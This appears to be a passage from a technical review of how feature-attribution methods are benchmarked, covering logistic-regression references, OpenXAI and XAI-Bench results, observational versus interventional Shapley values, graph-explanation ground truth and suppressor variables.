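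Zhang and colleagues write that a model diagnosing cancer should focus on the lesion and not on artefacts. To check this, a hospital needs an attribution method that will highlight an artefact if the network uses it. Choosing the method that agrees most with the annotations works against that aim, because it favours methods whose maps fall on the lesion regardless of what the network uses.

### Akhavan Rahnama's case for transparent models

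Akhavan Rahnama sorts evaluations into five families and finds the blame problem in all but one. Three of them are removal and stability tests, benchmarks on synthetic data, and studies with human judges. In some of the human studies, people use the attribution to try to predict the model's output. They may succeed with a poor attribution because they know the subject, or fail with a good one because they don't.

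The fourth family compares attributions before and after the researcher randomises some or all of the model's weights. If a method explains the model, its attributions should change when the weights do. Adebayo and colleagues introduced two such tests in 2018 and found that some methods produced similar maps for the original and randomised models. Akhavan Rahnama objects that a randomised network may still work, in which case similar maps could be correct. He cites studies in which networks learned useful patterns from random or corrupted labels. This is weak support in the case of complete randomisation, because those networks were trained, whereas a network with entirely random weights retains nothing of what it learned. The objection is stronger when only one layer is randomised.

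The fifth family uses transparent models. A logistic regression computes the log odds of its prediction as a sum:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability, $b$ is a constant, and $w_i$ is the coefficient of feature $i$. Researchers don't have to alter the input or assume that the model learned the intended rule or reasons like a person. If the model picked up a spurious correlation, the coefficients include it, and so does the reference answer. Akhavan Rahnama argues that if an attribution differs from the reference, the attribution must be wrong.

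He also concedes that researchers have to define the reference separately for each type of transparent model. The method extends to linear regression and to Gaussian naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, because their outputs also split into one term per feature. A small decision tree is just as easy to read, but its rules combine features, so researchers have to decide how to divide the credit among them. To compare attributions with the reference on tabular data, he leans towards rank correlation, since users usually see features sorted by importance.

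Another difficulty is that one transparent model can supply two references, the coefficients $w_i$ or the products $w_i x_i$. Akhavan Rahnama prefers the products because they differ between inputs. This reason is weaker if the question is which feature to change, because the slope of the log odds is the same for every input.

The products also have a hidden baseline of zero. If an applicant's debt ratio is 0.5, which is also the average, and its coefficient is 2, the product is 1. Subtracting the average from everyone's debt ratio and adjusting the constant $b$ to compensate leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but this applicant's product becomes 0. Akhavan Rahnama criticises tests that replace features with their averages because a feature at its average automatically gets no importance, but his products also give no importance to a feature whose value is zero.

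Coefficients, by contrast, depend on a feature's units but do not change when a constant is added to the feature. Measuring age in months instead of years divides its coefficient by 12 but leaves the product of coefficient and feature value unchanged. A transparent model therefore removes the doubt about what the model learned, but a low score can still result from a flaw in the reference.

### OpenXAI's logistic regressions

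The results that Agarwal and colleagues obtained with OpenXAI show how much the choice of reference matters. Besides their neural networks, they trained a logistic regression on each of the seven real datasets and used its coefficients as the reference answer for every test case. One dataset is HELOC, which describes 9,871 applicants for home-equity credit by 23 features. The average rank correlations with the coefficients were:

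| Dataset | Random | Plain gradient | LIME | Gradient times input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.215 | 0.319 |
| COMPAS | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.320 | 0.287 |
| Framingham Heart Study | −0.013 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.280 | 0.208 |
| German Credit | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.122 | −0.001 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −0.006 | 1.000 | 0.920 | −0.006 | −0.053 |
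| HELOC | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| Pima Indians Diabetes | −0.076 | 1.000 | 0.986 | −0.047 | −0.047 |

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients also scored 1.000 on every dataset. Read as a league table, this is a triumph for gradients and a disaster for SHAP. But the perfect scores follow from the definition of a logistic regression. Differentiating its predicted probability gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,w_i$$

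The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive and the same for every feature of a given input, so multiplying the coefficients by it to get the gradient doesn't change their order. The gradient would therefore score 1.000 on any logistic regression, however well the model fits the data. SmoothGrad and OpenXAI's version of Integrated Gradients average this expression over several points, which changes only the factor in front of $w_i$. For these three methods, the test checks little more than whether the code works.

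The scores for LIME are more informative because LIME has no access to the coefficients and estimates the local slope from 1,000 samples around the input. Its scores of 0.876 on Adult Income and 0.995 on German Credit measure how well it recovers the order of the coefficients.

SHAP instead measures how much each feature contributed to a given prediction. For the log odds of a logistic regression, the interventional Shapley value with baseline $x'$ is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. With a baseline of zero, this is $w_i x_i$, which ranks the features in the same order as gradient times input. OpenXAI's SHAP scores are close to those of gradient times input on most of the datasets and identical on HELOC, as expected if both measure contributions from zero.

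Using $w_i x_i$ as the reference answer would reverse the result, even with the same models and attributions. Gradient times input would score 1.000 on every dataset. Because rank correlation is symmetric, the plain gradient would get the scores that gradient times input has now (0.291 on HELOC and −0.006 on Give Me Some Credit).

The other scores for HELOC support this explanation. OpenXAI computes the share of top features that an attribution has in common with the reference, and the share that also have the right sign. Both are 0.195 for SHAP, so it almost never got the sign of a shared feature wrong. Random scores get 0.149 and 0.076, because a random sign is wrong half the time. OpenXAI rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1, so $w_i x_i$ cannot have the opposite sign to $w_i$, but a feature with a large coefficient and a value near zero drops far down the ranking.

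SHAP's score should rise when the features of an input have similar values, since the products then follow the order of the coefficients more closely. SHAP scored 0.868 on the synthetic dataset that comes with OpenXAI. Its scores on the same type of model range from −0.053 to 0.868, probably because the two questions have similar answers on some datasets and different ones on others, rather than because the method is that erratic.

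Whether SHAP beats random scores can also depend on the similarity measure. On HELOC, SHAP ordered 60.3% of feature pairs the same way as the coefficients, compared with 50.0% for random scores. But on the measure that counts top features in exactly the right position, SHAP scored 0.029, below the 0.046 for random scores.

### Why PGI gives the same ranking

OpenXAI also ran its removal tests on the logistic regressions. On HELOC, the prediction gap on important features (PGI) was 0.076 for the plain gradient, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random scores. This appears to confirm independently that gradients are better, since PGI does not use the reference answer.

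It is not independent. PGI's noise has the same typical size for every feature, so the log odds change by the sum of $w_i$ times the noise on feature $i$, taken over the top $k$ features. For small changes, the average effect on the probability is

$$\mathrm{PGI}_k \approx 0.08\; p(1-p)\sqrt{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} w_i^2}$$

where 0.08 is the average size of the noise. The feature values appear only in $p(1-p)$, which does not depend on the ranking. For every $k$, the way to get the highest PGI is to choose the $k$ features with the largest coefficients, regardless of sign. This holds for larger changes too, because the probability always rises with the log odds, so a wider spread in the log odds means a larger average change in the probability.

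All the HELOC features are continuous, so the argument applies to the whole dataset. Apart from random variation in the noise, no attribution method could beat the gradient's 0.076 on that model. By the same reasoning, the gradient's score of 0.073 for noise on the unimportant features (PGU) is the lowest possible. SHAP scored 0.096 and random attributions scored 0.098. The rank correlation, PGI and PGU all favour attributions that follow the order of the coefficients, so their agreement counts as a single finding.

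The argument does not cover discrete features, which OpenXAI flips. On Adult Income, which has many discrete features, LIME got a PGI of 0.126 and the gradient got 0.124, even though LIME's ranking was worse by OpenXAI's reference answer. This shows that a removal test can score an attribution slightly above one that matches the reference.

### How realistic a logistic regression is

The neural network was much more accurate than the logistic regression on only one of these datasets, the Pima diabetes data, where it classified 77.9% of test cases correctly, compared with 69.5%. On HELOC, the neural network scored 73.9% and the logistic regression 72.4%. The logistic regression was slightly more accurate on COMPAS, German Credit and Give Me Some Credit. A lender could reasonably use logistic regression, which makes it a realistic model for testing attribution methods in lending.

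A method's performance on a simple model is a poor guide to its performance on a more complicated one. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients differ in where they measure the slope. On a logistic regression the relative slopes are the same everywhere, so all three methods produce the same ranking and the test cannot distinguish them. These rankings also cannot reveal the gradient's failure where a neural network's output is flat. Naive Bayes is a slightly broader test because the term for each feature can curve, but its log odds still contain no interactions between features.

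## Synthetic data with a known distribution

True Shapley values can serve as the reference answer for any model, including a neural network, whose weights can't be interpreted directly like those of a logistic regression. Computing them requires the model's expected output when some features are fixed and the rest vary, which depends on the distribution of the data. This distribution is unknown for real data, but researchers using XAI-Bench, the 2021 library by Liu and colleagues, choose it when they generate synthetic data.

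### Expected outputs with features missing

Suppose a lender wants its model's average output for all applicants who are 34 years old and earn 52,000 dollars. This average is a conditional expectation. A file of several thousand records may not contain a single such applicant, in which case the lender has to estimate the average, for instance from similar applicants. Shapley values need an expectation for every subset of the features, which means 32 for five features and over a million for twenty. Many of these subsets will have hardly any matching records. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that Shapley values based on conditional expectations are highly sensitive to this sparsity and can be counterintuitive.

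Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, extended KernelSHAP to correlated features and simulated data so they could check their estimates against true Shapley values. XAI-Bench turns this approach into a reusable benchmark and includes a version of their method under the name SHAPR.

The calculation is simplest for features with a multivariate Gaussian distribution. Call the fixed features $S$ and the missing ones $R$. Given the fixed values $x_S$, the missing features again have a Gaussian distribution, with this mean and covariance:

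$$\mu_{R|S} = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{R|S} = \Sigma_{RR} - \Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SR}$$

Here $\mu$ contains the means of the features and $\Sigma$ their covariances, so $\Sigma_{RS}$ contains the covariances between missing and fixed features. Take two standard normal features with correlation 0.5. If the first is 1, the second has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. Liu and colleagues print a plus sign in the covariance formula, which would give a variance of 1.25. The minus sign, which Aas and colleagues use, is correct, because learning the value of one Gaussian feature cannot make a correlated one more uncertain.

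For a linear model, the expected output is the output at the conditional mean. For a neural network, the program has to draw samples from the conditional distribution, run the network on each and average the results. Drawing more samples reduces the sampling error in this average, but it would not correct a wrong guess about the distribution of real data.

### XAI-Bench's features and labels

XAI-Bench can generate features from Gaussian distributions, mixtures of Gaussians and multinomial distributions (counts that add up to a fixed total), and it has a formula for the conditional distributions of each. In the main experiments, every feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and every pair of features has the same correlation $\rho$, so the experimenter can raise $\rho$ from 0 to 0.99 without changing the rest of the set-up.

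There are four kinds of label function. The versions for five features are as follows:

| Kind | How the features determine the label |
|---|---|
| Linear | $4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$ |
| Piecewise linear | A weighted sum whose weights reverse their order when the sum of the features is not positive |
| Piecewise constant | A step function of each of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, added together |
| Nonlinear additive | $\sin x_1 + \lvert x_2\rvert + x_3^2 + e^{x_4}$ |

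The fifth feature has no effect in three of the four versions, including the piecewise constant one, where the fourth feature has no effect either. XAI-Bench rescales the labels to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a model that always predicts the average has a mean squared error of 1 on every dataset.

The experimenter trains a model on 1,000 of these artificial cases and explains its predictions for 100 others. The experimenter computes the true Shapley values from the trained model and the distribution of the features, without using the label function. The values therefore reflect the rule the network learned, even if it differs from the one used to generate the labels. For this reason, the objection that a model may ignore the features its designer intended it to use largely doesn't apply to this score.

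### Two sets of true Shapley values

Even with a known model and a known distribution, there can be two "true" answers, because Shapley values can be observational (conditional) or interventional. Take the two standard normal features with correlation 0.5 again, and let the model be $f = x_2$, so that it ignores $x_1$ completely. Both features have the value 1. The expected outputs are:

| Fixed features | Observational expectation | Interventional expectation |
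|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 0.5 | 0 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the second row, where the conditional version raises the expected value of $x_2$ to 0.5 and the interventional version leaves it at its average of 0.

In the observational version, $x_1$ adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. Feature $x_2$ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.75. The interventional values are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

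This choice affects the scores in XAI-Bench, which compares attributions with the true Shapley values by their Pearson correlation, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. If we add a third, independent feature to the example, also with the value 1, and use the model $f = x_2 + 0.2x_3$, the observational values are $(0.25, 0.75, 0.2)$ and the interventional values are $(0, 1, 0.2)$. A method that computed the interventional values perfectly would then score 0.96 instead of 1 against the observational reference. It would also rank $x_3$ above $x_1$, the reverse of their order in the reference.

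### Choosing between them

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is the right one. A model's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, you set it to a value and let the others vary as they normally would. Setting $x_1$ in the model $f = x_2$ doesn't change the output, so the score of $x_1$ should be 0. On this view, Aas and colleagues were mistaken in trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

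The same experiment can thus be interpreted in opposite ways under the two papers' views. Aas and colleagues fitted a linear regression to three Gaussian features and measured accuracy against observational reference values. They found that the original KernelSHAP was less accurate than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. But KernelSHAP assumes independent features, so in practice it estimates the interventional values, which Janzing and colleagues would regard as correct at any correlation.

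The main objection to the interventional version is that, like a removal test, it runs the model on out-of-distribution inputs. Even so, it has become the usual choice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, use it by default.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. They tested both on the loan and drug examples that Liu and colleagues later borrowed. For the loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults and ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values. They then replaced up to ten of the features with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.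 This was almost guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly its interventional Shapley value.

Their second example used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and an artificial drug response, computed as the sum of 40 of the 1,000 genes plus noise. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. This helps a biologist looking for genes to test, but it does not make the ranking a better description of the lasso. Chen and colleagues also tried an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and found that this spread the credit without the need for observational values.

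Observational values can also reveal that a model's inputs act as proxies for a feature it doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it received observational importance because it is correlated with features that were inputs. An auditor might want to find such proxies for a protected attribute such as ethnicity, although Chen and colleagues concede that a plain correlation analysis could find them too.

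Interventional values are the better reference for a benchmark of which features a model uses, because they assign zero attribution to features the model ignores. There is also some evidence that observational values can mislead readers. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods with human analysts, found that observational values significantly raised the analysts' confidence without improving their accuracy.

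*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a third version, in which fixing a feature changes the missing ones only if it causes them. In the example with $f = x_2$, the causal values are 0.25 and 0.75 if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, but 0 and 1 if a hidden common cause produces their correlation. The data can have the same distribution in both cases, so knowing the distribution is not enough to compute these values. XAI-Bench would also have to specify the causes.

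*MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) is a benchmark for data that vary over space and time, such as recordings of body movement. It grades each method against the answer that the method estimates, so methods don't lose points for differing from the other answer. It uses the interventional answer for methods that fill in missing values without regard to the rest of the input, and the observational answer for methods that predict missing values from the visible ones.

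They compute their reference answers by running the network once on the average of many possible values of the missing features, rather than averaging the network's outputs over those values. The two calculations give the same result for a linear model but generally not for others. For $f = |x|$ with a standard normal $x$, the average output is about 0.80, while the output at the average is 0. XAI-Bench averages the outputs, so the two benchmarks could assign different true Shapley values to the same network and data.

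### A neural network at correlation 0.5

XAI-Bench supports both versions, but its published definitions use observational expectations. It scores methods in five ways, including ROAR and infidelity. The score called GT-Shapley is the Pearson correlation with the true Shapley values. What Liu and colleagues call faithfulness is much narrower than the general idea:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \mathrm{corr}_i\Big(w_i,\ \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x')\mid x'_j = x_j \text{ for all } j \neq i] - f(x)\,\big|\Big)$$

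For each feature $i$, the program removes that feature alone, fills in its value from the others and records the size of the change in output. It then correlates these changes with the attribution scores $w_i$. As printed, the formula takes the absolute value of the changes but not of the scores. For $f = x_1 - 2x_2$ with independent features and $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the correct contributions are $(1, -2)$ and the changes are $(1, 2)$. Their correlation is −1, so a correct attribution gets the lowest possible score.

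Monotonicity adds the features one at a time, starting with the highest score, and compares each feature's effect with the next one's. Liu and colleagues describe it as the share of steps at which the more important feature has the larger effect. But their formula reverses the inequality, so it counts the steps at which the less important feature has at least as large an effect.

They trained a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, on the nonlinear additive labels with $\rho = 0.5$ and obtained these results (higher is better):

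| Method | GT-Shapley | Faithfulness | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.543 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.535 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 |
| Random | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 |

MAPLE fits a local linear model, as LIME does, but chooses the neighbouring cases and the features differently. L2X selects the features that carry the most information about the output. BreakDown divides the prediction among the features by adding them in a single order, choosing the one with the greatest effect at each step.

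SHAPR was designed for correlated features, so its lead over SHAP is expected. But part of the 0.12 gap may reflect a difference in definition, because SHAPR estimates the observational values used as the reference here and SHAP does not. SHAPR was also the only method for which Liu and colleagues changed the default settings. L2X was at a disadvantage because it had only 1,000 examples to learn from, whereas its original version learned from a million.

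BreakDown comes last on GT-Shapley and first on monotonicity. Liu and colleagues attribute its high monotonicity to its greedy choice of features, which suits a score that adds features in order of importance. But there is little difference to explain, because all the monotonicity scores lie between 0.517 and 0.562, with standard deviations of about 0.02. (The paper gives the number of runs as ten in one place and three in another.) SHAPR agrees closely with the true Shapley values, yet its monotonicity is only 0.025 above that of random numbers. Monotonicity therefore barely distinguishes a good attribution from a useless one, whichever way the inequality runs in the code.

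breakDown's agreement with GT-Shapley was no better than chance, which is harder to explain. When a model is a sum of one-feature terms and the features are independent, each feature adds the same amount in every order, so breakDown's single order should give the Shapley values exactly. The network learned from labels of this form, and SHAP reached 0.810 despite a correlation of 0.5. The breakDown result may therefore be due to a fault in how the benchmark ran the method or read its output, rather than a weakness of the method itself.

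### Faithfulness as correlation rises

Liu and colleagues then varied $\rho$ and the type of label. On the linear labels with independent features, most methods scored above 0.9 on faithfulness. Scores generally fell as the correlation rose, and LIME's fell by as much as 90% at $\rho = 0.99$. MAPLE's scores stayed fairly stable on the nonlinear additive and piecewise constant labels. In a separate comparison of models on the piecewise constant labels, most methods did well on a linear regression up to $\rho = 0.75$. MAPLE did much worse on a decision tree than on the other models.

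The faithfulness score depends on the correlation between features as well as on the attribution method, so a poor score on correlated features doesn't by itself show that the method failed. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $x_1 = 0.99$ and $x_2 = 1$, if the features are independent, removing $x_1$ changes the output by 2.97 and removing $x_2$ changes it by 1. The interventional contributions are also 2.97 and 1, so their faithfulness is a perfect 1.

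If the correlation between the features rises to 0.99, the model, the input and the interventional contributions stay the same. But given $x_2 = 1$, the expected value of $x_1$ is exactly its actual value, 0.99, so replacing $x_1$ with its expected value doesn't change the output. Replacing $x_2$ in the same way changes the output by about 0.02. The attribution now ranks the features in the opposite order from the changes, and its faithfulness drops to −1. Faithfulness is a correlation, which has to be 1 or −1 with only two features, so the example exaggerates the fall, but the same thing can happen with five features. When features are highly correlated, the score depends on small gaps between each feature's value and the value predicted from the others.

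The sharp drop in LIME's score is therefore weak evidence that it describes the network badly. Its weights could have stayed close to the network's true slopes while the score fell. The weights may also have become less accurate, since LIME queries the network on out-of-distribution inputs that break the correlation. Scoring the same attributions against interventional expectations, which the library supports, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

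### What the simple labels leave out

This design lets researchers change one property of the data at a time. In a real dataset, they couldn't double the correlation between income and age while keeping everything else the same. XAI-Bench can also imitate the correlations in two real datasets, on wine quality and forest fires, but the labels in its main experiments are much simpler than those in most real problems.

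Three of the four label functions are sums of one-feature terms. Only the piecewise linear labels contain interactions, because the sign of the sum of all the features decides which weights apply. A network that learns an additive function well has few interactions between features, and dividing credit for interactions is the difficult part of computing Shapley values. For example, if $f = x_1x_2$ with independent standard normal features, both at 1, the output is 1 and each Shapley value is 0.5. Removing either feature reduces the output to 0, so a method that tests one feature at a time would give each a score of 1, for a total of 2. The same method would make no error on a purely additive model with independent features.

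Later simulations have added interactions between features. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) used eight Gaussian features and a function that combines a cosine of each feature with two sets of products between pairs of features. They compared ways of estimating observational Shapley values, including TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. Simpler regression methods performed worse than TabPFN because they could not capture the products, so purely additive labels would have hidden much of the difference.

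Gaussian features also bias a benchmark toward methods that assume Gaussian or nearly Gaussian data. In the same study, these methods gave the most accurate estimates on Gaussian features, but their accuracy deteriorated notably when Olsen and Christensen switched to the Burr distribution. This bias does not explain SHAPR's lead in XAI-Bench, because Liu and colleagues used the variant that draws on similar training cases and makes no Gaussian assumption. But a Gaussian benchmark cannot show how well a method would handle skewed data, such as incomes.

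The number of features is also limited, since each extra one doubles the number of subsets. Papillon and colleagues evaluate every subset only when there are at most 12 units to score. For larger problems, they sample the subsets and measure the remaining error, or they combine features into units such as a whole joint or a time window. They found that this grouping affected the quality of the attributions more than the method of filling in missing values did. Filling in values with a learned model of the data helped only when that model was accurate. They could establish this on five synthetic datasets, where the true values were available. On their three real datasets (walking patients, heart recordings and environmental sounds), they had to rely on removal tests, and the best-scoring method varied between the standard tests.

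## When a trained model ignores the features that made the labels

XAI-Bench computes its true Shapley values from the trained model. Many synthetic benchmarks use a simpler reference answer, the features that the generator used to produce the labels, and score attributions by whether they find those features. This reference, called data ground truth, is right only if the trained model relies on the same features. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) made this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. They discussed graph neural networks, which make predictions from nodes and the edges between them, but the objection applies to any kind of data.

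### A correct attribution that scores zero

In the OpenXAI paper, Agarwal and colleagues restate the objection with four features. The labels depend only on A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D. A model trained on this data may rely on C and D and still be very accurate. An attribution to C and D is then correct about the model, but the benchmark scores it as wrong.

Suppose all four features are standard normal, both correlations are 0.99, and the label is positive whenever A + B is. A model that uses the sign of C + D and ignores A and B gets 95.5% of the labels right. A correct attribution for this model ranks C and D highest, but the reference features are A and B, so the benchmark counts both as wrong. Choosing two of the four features at random would get one right on average, so the benchmark would score the correct attribution below a random one.

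A model that relies only on C and D is an extreme case. With enough data, training should favour A and B, because they predict the labels perfectly. But if C and D are exact copies of A and B, the data favours neither pair, and the usual penalties on large weights tend to spread the model's weight over all four. The benchmark would then count half of a correct attribution as error, and high test accuracy would not reveal the problem.

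Agarwal and colleagues also direct the criticism at XAI-Bench, although that library's true Shapley values escape it.

### Redundant, trivial and missing answers

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) lists synthetic data generation as one of three areas with common pitfalls in evaluating explanations for graph networks. Graph benchmarks often plant a small pattern, called a motif, in a larger random graph. In BA-Shapes, the motif is a "house" of five nodes, a square with a triangle on top, and the network has to identify which nodes belong to a house. The reference answer is the whole house, but part of it may be enough to identify it. If a network has learned to detect triangles, a correct attribution covers only three of the house's six edges, and its overlap with the reference is 0.5.

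Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) discuss such redundant answers in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, which introduces the GraphXAI library. (Its first author also led the work on OpenXAI.) Their example is MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. Carbon rings with either an NH₂ or an NO₂ group are valid reasons for the label. GraphXAI therefore accepts several reference answers and scores an attribution by its overlap with the closest one:

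$$\mathrm{GEA} = \max_{M^g \in \zeta} \frac{|M^g \cap M^p|}{|M^g \cup M^p|}$$

Here $M^p$ is the set of nodes or edges that the attribution marks as important, and $\zeta$ is the set of acceptable answers. This solves half of the problem, because a method no longer loses points when the network relies on a different valid reason from the one expected. But if a molecule contains both groups and the network uses only NO₂, an attribution that marks NH₂ still gets a full score. The formula also needs a complete list of acceptable answers, and a network may use one that no chemist has listed.

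Other references are too easy to find. Agarwal and colleagues warn that trivial baselines, such as a random node or edge, can recover the reference in some existing datasets. If only eight edges can affect a prediction and six of them form the house, six edges chosen at random from those eight will include 4.5 of the house's edges on average, so a method with 75% precision on this graph does no better than random choice.

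A reference can also be missing. Suppose every graph in a dataset contains either a house or a ring of five nodes. A network can detect the triangle in a house and, if there isn't one, predict "ring" by default from a constant term. No edge of the ring contributes to that prediction, so a correct attribution has nothing to mark. Faber and colleagues list this as one of five pitfalls, another of which is using a network whose architecture does not suit the task. Healthy CT scans present the same difficulty because they have no lesion to mark.

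Weak models make these problems worse. Even when only one pattern determines the labels, an inaccurate network may be using something else, and the reference is then a poor guide to its predictions. In BAGEL, Rathee and colleagues also note that it is not always clear whether the model used the ground truth.

Faber and colleagues responded with new tasks. The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* contains three experiments, on the spread of an infection, communities in a graph and negative evidence. A survey table in *GraphFramEx* (2022) lists the five methods they tested: saliency, occlusion, Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer. The infection task shows how careful design can limit redundancy. If the label is a node's distance from the nearest infected node, and only one shortest path connects them, a network can hardly get the distance right without using that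 path. If a node is equally near two infected nodes, the network can use either path, so the designer has to leave that node out of the evaluation.

Careful design makes the network more likely to use the intended evidence but doesn't prove that it does. One quick check is to run a removal test on both the reference and its inverse, as Amara and colleagues did. If the inverse does better, either the reference or the test is flawed.

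*Zorro* (2021) calls the general difficulty a dilemma, since collecting the true explanation would be like "asking the trained model what it was thinking about". Its experiments combine real graphs without a reference, removal with retraining, and synthetic graphs with a known answer, because each approach makes different simplifying assumptions. Combining them is sensible, although a method that does well on all three may be benefiting from a different flaw in each.

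### Suppressor variables

One might hope that a good enough model would always rely on the features related to the label. Haufe and colleagues (2014) gave a simple counterexample in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*:

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Here $y$ is the quantity to predict, and $d$ is a disturbance independent of it. At a weighbridge, for example, $y$ could be the load on a truck and $d$ the truck's empty weight. The scale shows their sum, $x_1$, and a second record, $x_2$, contains the empty weight. All values are in tonnes above or below average, and both $y$ and $d$ have a variance of 1.

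The best model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which recovers the load exactly. A model that uses only $x_1$ can explain at most half of the variance in the load. So $x_2$ is very useful, even though it is independent of $y$ and you can't infer anything about a truck's load from its empty weight alone. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because the model uses it to cancel the noise in another feature.

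The A-B-C-D problem shrinks as the model gets closer to the rule that made the labels. Here, improving the model makes it rely more on $x_2$.

Haufe and colleagues were concerned with how neuroscientists read the weights of linear models. A sensor that records only noise can get a large weight because the model subtracts its signal from that of another sensor. A researcher who takes the weight as a sign of brain activity near the first sensor will look in the wrong place. They proposed multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. In the weighbridge example this gives

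$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the suppressor gets a score of zero. Wilming and colleagues (2022) turned this into a benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They require an important feature to have a statistical association with the target, and they count any importance given to a suppressor as a false positive.

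Standard attribution methods do not meet this requirement. Take a truck that is 2 tonnes heavier than average and carries 1 tonne more than average, so that $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$:

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline zero | 3 | −2 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 3 | −2 |
| Observational Shapley value (normal features) | 1.25 | −0.25 |
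| Weights times covariance | 1 | 0 |

Even the observational Shapley value, which is described as "true to the data", gives $x_2$ some of the credit. Knowing $x_2$ alone doesn't change the expected load, but once $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ shows how much of the reading comes from the truck. The Shapley value averages the contribution of $x_2$ over both orders in which the features can be added. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many popular methods on a two-feature classification problem. Most of the methods gave the suppressor non-zero importance when the noise in the two features was correlated.

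*XAI-TRIS*, by Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), extends the test to images and nonlinear problems. It includes one linear and three nonlinear kinds of classification problem. Each image contains a small Tetris-like shape on a noisy background, and the reference answer marks the pixels that carry information about the class. Popular methods often did no better than random scores or an edge detector, and they gave importance to pixels unrelated to the class. Attributions also differed greatly between network architectures.

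On the opposing view, a feature is important to a model if changing it changes the output. Sundararajan and colleagues use a version of this as an axiom: if an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. When two trucks have the same scale reading but different empty weights, the model's outputs differ, so the axiom requires a non-zero score for $x_2$, while Wilming and colleagues require zero. No experiment can settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the score should mean.

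Either answer can mislead someone asking the other question. If the recorded empty weights are faulty, every load estimate will be wrong, and an engineer looking for the cause needs an attribution that credits $x_2$. But a manager who sees a large score for $x_2$ may wrongly conclude that a truck's empty weight is correlated with its load.

A benchmark of how features contribute to a model's output should include suppressors in its reference answer. If a network uses background pixels to cancel noise in the shape, an accurate attribution would mark those pixels and score poorly on XAI-TRIS. The results therefore show that a heatmap is unsafe evidence of where the information about a class lies, which is how many doctors and scientists would want to read it, but they do not show that the methods misdescribe the networks. The images with uncorrelated background noise are more informative about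 the methods, because the background cannot help a network cancel noise there. If a method marks the background of those images, either the method is at fault or the network has learned something useless.

### OpenXAI's separated clusters

OpenXAI's synthetic data generator, SynthGauss, is an attempt to make data ground truth and model ground truth coincide. It places cases in $K$ clusters, each with a normal distribution in which the features are independent and have a variance of 1. Every cluster $k$ has a mask $m_k$ of zeros and ones, which says which features influence the labels there, and a vector of weights $w_k$. The label depends on the weighted sum of the unmasked features:

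$$\text{label of } x \text{ in cluster } k \;=\; \text{a function, such as a sigmoid, of } (m_k \odot w_k)\cdot x$$

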